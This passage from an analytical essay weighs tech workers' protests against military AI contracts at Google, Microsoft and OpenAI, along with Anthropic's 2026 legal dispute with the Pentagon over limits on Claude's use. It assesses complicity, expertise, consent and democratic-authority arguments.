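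Abdalla also argues that protests succeed less often than they used to, because companies retaliate more and sign contracts they cannot easily leave. The cases at Google fit this argument, but Abdalla counted actions and did not score their outcomes, so the claim rests on well-known examples such as Maven. Abdalla favours more radical tactics, and the argument for them is stronger if moderate ones have stopped working.

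### Why AI workers had bargaining power

When Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed activism by AI workers between 2013 and 2019, Maven looked like the start of a trend. His review included academics as well as company employees. In one of his examples, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

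Belfield defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side if it refuses to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He took five factors from research on unions and judged that four of them favoured AI workers:

- Tech products need constant maintenance, and many of the companies sell to consumers, so management cannot easily sit out a dispute or ignore bad publicity.
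- The companies depend on highly skilled people who are hard to replace.
- Demand for those people exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- AI workers had shown that they were willing to act together, and some had resigned.

The fifth factor, bargaining structure, favoured employers. Few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they left.

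Belfield expected most of these conditions to last, but he thought the future would depend on whether the supply of AI talent caught up with demand and whether the growing community of AI workers stayed united.

Later events support Belfield's worry about unity, if signatures are a fair measure of it. His emphasis on scarce talent fits those events less well, since scarcity did not stop Google's Pentagon contract in 2026. His paper opens with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there are too few of them to meet demand. But scarcity perhaps gives workers power only when enough of them are prepared to leave over the same issue at the same time.

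Belfield's analysis also leaves out much of what the government can do. In an appendix he treated employees, managers and the US government as parties who all had to agree before leading AI companies would take on widespread military work. This described 2018 fairly well, but not 2026, when the government punished Anthropic for refusing. The Pentagon also had other suppliers by then, so employees at one company could push the work towards a competitor but could no longer block it.

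Belfield's account of the early successes may still be right, but he chose his cases to illustrate an argument. He did not collect a set of successes and failures and check whether the five factors distinguished them. His explanation of why Google gave way over Maven is therefore plausible, but his paper does not test it.

### From social causes to labour organising

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, come closer to a statistical test, though of a different outcome. They asked why software engineers and other well-paid tech professionals, who had rarely organised before, began campaigning over pay and working conditions after 2017. Using an original dataset of activism at tech companies, they separated protests about social causes from protests about employees' own jobs and used regression analysis to test whether one predicted the other.

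Social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that professionals start out wanting their work to benefit society. Protesting together creates solidarity among them, management's reaction creates conflict, and some then begin to organise as employees.

The time lag makes it less likely that labour disputes caused the social protests, but it does not prove that the social protests caused the labour disputes. A company with harsh managers or a politically active workforce might have more of both. The regression also cannot show whether protest changes contracts, because it predicts further activism, not concessions.

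DeepMind seems to fit the pattern, since its London staff sought a union after objecting to military contracts. If Tan and colleagues are right, a protest that fails to stop a contract may still leave employees better organised for the next dispute.

### How companies respond

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied what happens after people challenge an AI system. They gathered candidate cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the news, and narrowed 87 to 43. Each case had to involve identifiable people making specific demands of an identifiable company or public body. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and resolved the disagreements through discussion and further sources.

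Pi and colleagues identified six ways in which institutions resist:

- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting who can challenge them, and where
- defending the system as the best option
- keeping information secret
- making small or slow concessions

Several of these match what Google and Microsoft did. Google played down Maven by calling it "non-offensive", and Microsoft pointed out that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Pi and colleagues cite Nimbus as an example of a contract that shuts out protest in advance.

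They found that victories were often partial or reversible, and that a large, visible coalition was not enough to win one. Challenges did best when people could trace a clear harm to a particular decision and the institution had an easy alternative. In four such cases, including the challenge to the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, the institution backed down within the year. Challenges stalled when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened one of the institution's core interests.

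These findings cannot show how often protest succeeds. The researchers stopped adding cases once new ones no longer produced new themes, which is a good way to find variety but not to estimate frequencies. They relied on public sources, so quiet settlements and forgotten failures are missing. They inferred what mattered in each case after they knew how it had ended. Most of the 43 cases concern matters such as welfare benefits, chatbots and facial recognition, where the people harmed can often sue, while employees protesting on behalf of people in another country usually can't.

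Their point about tracing harm does help explain the difference between Nimbus and Azure. Pi and colleagues class the harm from Nimbus as anticipated. That is debatable given the Israeli official's remark about its use in battle, but opponents could not point to a specific operation that Google's services had made possible. Microsoft's critics were in much the same position until The Guardian published its investigation. Microsoft could also disable a few subscriptions while keeping the rest of its business with Israel, which made it fairly easy to concede.

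## Arguments for and against workers shaping military AI policy

Defenders of tech workers' protests tend to conflate three claims: that employees may refuse certain work, that they should influence which contracts their company accepts, and that they should influence how the state uses AI in war and surveillance. Aboussad made at least the first two, objecting both to writing the code herself and to Microsoft's Israeli contracts.

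An argument strong enough to justify an engineer's refusal to work on military AI may be too weak to justify cancelling a contract or changing state policy. A manager can accommodate a refusal by moving the engineer to another team. Cancelling a contract affects the customer and everyone else at the company, and changing state policy affects people who have never worked in tech.

### Complicity

The argument from complicity assumes that it is wrong to contribute knowingly to serious, unjustified harm. It applies to an employee only if the customer is causing such harm, the employee's work contributes to it, and the employee knows this or could find out fairly easily.

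People disagree about the harm. An employee who thinks Israel fought a justified war in Gaza can accept the whole argument and keep working. For other employees, the decision to stay depends a lot on how close their work is to the harm.

Nasr was close to it because he worked on Azure, but he told In These Times in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that he had not known his work was contributing to Israel's military operations. The argument therefore applied to him only after he found out.

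The claim that the Israeli military was using speech-to-text code from Aboussad's team was plausible but unproven, and she had no obvious way to check it. A substantial chance of contributing to serious harm is still a reason to stop, though a weaker one than certainty, but it doesn't justify telling an audience that the military had used her code.

Agrawal did not work on AI, so at most she helped indirectly, by keeping the company running. If that makes her complicit, then so are Microsoft's canteen staff and shareholders, and perhaps its customers. A better argument is that, as a member of the organisation, she knew what Microsoft was selling and had some chance of influencing it, which gave her a reason to speak up even if her own work had nothing to do with Gaza.

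Complicity is therefore best as an argument for workers refusing to do the work themselves. It also gives them some reason to protest against a contract, because the code Aboussad had already written would stay in the product after she left. But a worker's good reason to protest does not give management a reason to meet her demands. Nor does complicity give employees special authority over state policy, since taxpayers are complicit too when they help pay for wars.

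### What employees know

Google employees appealed to their expertise in an April 2026 letter to Pichai. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, adding that the systems make mistakes (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). The argument is that engineers understand these failures better than ministers or judges do, and sometimes see misuse that nobody outside the company can see, so decision-makers would make better decisions after hearing from them.

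The part about misuse is weaker than it looks, because engineers may know very well how a model fails without knowing what a customer is doing with it, as Nasr's case shows. They would know even less about its use on classified networks, which are isolated from the public internet. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that the signers warned that Google's AI could end up in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees' knowledge. Their conclusion that Google should refuse all classified work is reasonable, but it rests on what employees would be unable to find out.

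In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. This division does not work for questions that are both technical and moral. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets by itself depends partly on its error rate, which engineers can measure. It also depends on how many mistaken deaths are acceptable, and engineers are no better than anyone else at judging that.

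Employees' inside knowledge is a good reason to consult them about both contracts and state policy, and to protect those who report misuse, but not to let them make the decisions.

### What employees agreed to

The HoloLens signers objected to Microsoft developing a weapon, not to every military sale. Their letter, which Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) quotes, acknowledged that the company had licensed technology to the US military before. They also called Microsoft's ethics review for AI "not robust enough", as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported.

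They argued that people take a job with some understanding of what their work is for, and that an employer who fundamentally changes that purpose should ask for their consent again. Aboussad could make much the same argument, since by her account Microsoft had presented her work as technology for people with disabilities.

One objection to giving workers a say is that employment contracts rarely let staff choose the customers, and anyone who dislikes those customers can leave. But leaving is harder for some employees, and those on work visas may also have to leave the country. A more serious objection is that the case for giving workers a say weakens over time, as new employees join knowing that the company sells to the military. Aboussad joined Microsoft about two years after Nadella publicly defended such sales, so she can't have been entirely surprised that it had military customers. But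 he was defending sales to the US Army, which are very different from storing a foreign intelligence unit's archive of phone calls.

The argument from consent mainly supports a right to move to other work. Microsoft had accepted something like this by October 2018, when Brad Smith wrote in a blog post that the company would keep supplying the US military but support employees who wanted to change projects. The HoloLens signers asked for more than the right to transfer.

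### Whether elected governments should decide

Nadella told them that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected institutions, and there is a serious argument for his position. If a few hundred engineers can block a weapon that Congress has paid for, they have more power over defence than other citizens do, and voters can't remove them as they could a government that misuses its armed forces.

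Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes this argument more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it may not build itself into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Opinio Juris called Nadella's answer an abdication of Microsoft's responsibility for how others use its technology. The criticism has some merit, because a government's authority to buy a weapon doesn't oblige a particular company to sell one. Companies turn down public contracts when the price is too low, and few people call that undemocratic. Legislators who want to compel a company to supply something can pass a law.

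Neither managers nor engineers are elected, and Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, notes that tech firms answer mainly to private interests rather than voters. The argument from democratic authority therefore supports the state over the company, but not executives over their staff. It counts most clearly against giving tech workers special power over state policy, since they can vote and lobby like other citizens.

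The argument also depends on the customer. Nadella spoke of institutions "that we have elected", and "we" includes many of Microsoft's employees when the customer is the US Army, but not when it is the Israeli military. Israelis have a reason to accept their government's decisions about defence because they elect it, but an American company has much less reason to carry those decisions out. The Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israel's national elections.

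Defenders of the sales could cite US policy, because the US government treats Israel as an ally and allows American companies to supply it. But the government has not ordered them to, so an employee who asks Microsoft to stop is not overriding a decision by Congress. Microsoft itself evidently felt free to cut off some services to Unit 8200 in 2025.

### Rivals and other suppliers

Some critics worry less about who decides than about democracies falling behind authoritarian governments in military AI. They argue that this will happen if engineers at the few companies building the most capable AI refuse military work while authoritarian governments continue it.

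Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he says he believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, its AI model.

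But Amodei wrote the statement to explain why Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon two uses of Claude. One was mass surveillance of Americans, which he considers incompatible with democratic values. The other was fully autonomous weapons. He thinks today's AI is too unreliable for them, though he allows that they may one day prove critical to national defence. His position seems the best reply to the security argument. Democracies need military AI, but that doesn't mean they need every use of it, and employees can oppose one contract without wanting to disarm their country.

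The displacement argument is that refusal achieves nothing because another supplier will do the work. Plenty of evidence supports it. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's work on drone footage after Google left Maven. When Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI had a deal within hours. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon.

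The argument that another company will do the work anyway is awkward to combine with the argument that refusal harms national security. Refusal weakens the country's defence only if the replacement is worse, slower or more expensive, and in that case the refusal has had an effect.

The objection that another company would take the work is also a weak reply to the argument from complicity. Most people would not accept "someone else would have done it" from a person who had helped with a serious wrong. The objection is much stronger against protesters who say that ending a contract will protect people, because the work may go to a company with fewer scruples.

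Employees can try to prevent this by acting together across companies. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff published an open letter accusing the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that its rivals would give in (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signers argued that this tactic could work only while people at each company didn't know where the others stood, so they made their own position public. The reasoning is sound, but employees don't sign the contracts, and knowing that staff elsewhere agreed with them was not enough to prevent the deals. OpenAI signed its deal almost at once, and Google followed in April.

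### Whom the protesters represent

When the HoloLens letter appeared, The Register (2019) compared its roughly 250 signatures with Microsoft's 131,000 employees, a share of about 0.2%. It also compared them with the 806 signatures on a British petition called "Justice for cats".

One fair objection to workers shaping military AI policy is that a small, determined group would be deciding for their colleagues. People who sign letters are not a random sample of those colleagues, some of whom are proud of their military work. People can also lose their jobs when a company loses a contract.

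A low number of signatures on a protest letter doesn't show that everyone else is content, because employees who have seen others lose their jobs may agree with the letter but be afraid to sign it. Employees also don't need majority support to refuse work on grounds of conscience. But protesters who want the company to change its contracts are making a decision for their colleagues, and they need some evidence that those colleagues agree.

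A secret ballot or elected staff representatives would give employees a say, but employees might then vote for a military contract. In a small CSET survey, more AI professionals felt positive than negative about Pentagon-funded work. People who want employees to have a say because they expect opposition to military AI may be disappointed.

### Companies as a check on surveillance

Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200 suggests another reason to want tech companies to refuse some work. Berger draws on the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who in 2018 called tech companies "surveillance intermediaries" because governments need their help to watch people. The companies can resist by redesigning their products, lobbying or going to court. Apple resisted when the FBI wanted it to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California.

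Apple was resisting a demand for access to a device, whereas Microsoft was supplying the storage that made surveillance on this scale possible, so it could withdraw it. Berger thinks this power matters because the usual checks are weak. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and Unit 8200 had a strong incentive to collect more data after failing to foresee the October 2023 attack.

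He is much less sure that companies will use the power well. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to mass surveillance itself and not just to storing the results in its cloud, should also worry about an intelligence agency's copies of Word and Excel. He wants companies to publish clear policies, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in these decisions. He also says companies have a duty not to shut down lawful, justified programmes. As an example of what can go wrong, Reis cites Elon Musk's satellite company Starlink, which has at different times granted and denied connections to Ukrainian and Russian forces during the war, on its own authority.

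Berger writes about companies and says little about their employees. Employees could act as a check on a company, since they may notice when it ignores its own policies. This would make it harder for executives to ignore violations, but it would not make anyone at the company answerable to the people under surveillance.

### When the company refuses

In early 2026 Anthropic itself refused a Pentagon demand over the use of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

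On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree and threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, but accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

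Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Calling the limits a "veto" is therefore an exaggeration, but the Pentagon had some grounds for concern. A senior official testified that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

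The courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and held that the company's good intentions made no difference under that law.

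Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

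Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but the parties disagree about what consequences a company should face for refusing work. Thayer's version of the democratic argument allows companies to refuse, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider, which is about as close to refusing as an existing supplier can get. If the government can respond by designating the company a security threat, companies have little freedom to refuse, and employees who persuade their company to refuse would expose it to the same treatment.

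Nearly 900 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI eventually signed the open letter. It asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 30 signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

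Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's limits (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). After signing, he told staff that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*). The letter's signers had asked for two limits that would apply to every operation, whatever they thought of a particular war, so his remark doesn't answer them.

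The court brief is the clearest case of tech workers trying to influence state policy, and also the easiest to defend. The workers signed as individuals and used their knowledge of the industry to argue that punishing Anthropic would damage the industry, an argument the judges were free to reject.

### Disruption and dismissal

Employees can be right about a contract and still protest in the wrong way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that civil disobedience is justified when the injustice is serious and clear and ordinary appeals have failed. He was writing about citizens and the state, and it is easier to leave a company than a country, but his conditions are still a reasonable guide to disruption at work. It also seems fair to expect protesters to keep the disruption proportionate and their accusations accurate, since the audience at a product event can't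 check those accusations on the spot.

Aboussad does fairly well by these standards. She briefly interrupted a product presentation and hurt nobody. Her colleagues had already tried several internal routes without success, so the confidential talk with her manager that Microsoft said she should have had would probably have added little. If every employee had to try every channel first, a company could put off protest indefinitely. She does worse on accuracy, because her phrase "AI weapons" overstated what reporters had found, and Microsoft's part in the surveillance was less clear in April 2025 than it became in August.

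The sit-in at Smith's office that August is harder to justify. Microsoft had just announced a second review, so the campaigners again had an ordinary way to press their case, although the first review had given them reason to distrust it. An occupation also stops people from using their workplace, which is more disruptive than an interruption that mainly gets their attention.

Microsoft's case for dismissing Aboussad is that a company must be able to hold an event without its own staff stopping it, whether or not the contracts were right. Forgiving interruptions only for causes it likes would mean taking sides among its employees, while forgiving them all would let anyone with a grievance disrupt an event. Aboussad had planned the protest and followed it with a mass email, so Microsoft could not treat it as a moment of anger. Protesters who break rules on principle often accept the penalty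 to show that they are serious. One can consistently think that Aboussad was right to protest and that Microsoft was entitled to dismiss her, even if a suspension would have been kinder.

This defence doesn't cover everything Microsoft did. The 2024 vigil didn't interrupt anyone's speech, but Microsoft still fired two of the organisers. The company also took steps to reduce political emails only weeks after telling Aboussad that she should have raised her concerns internally. Restricting what staff can say in internal channels makes it hard to insist that they use them.
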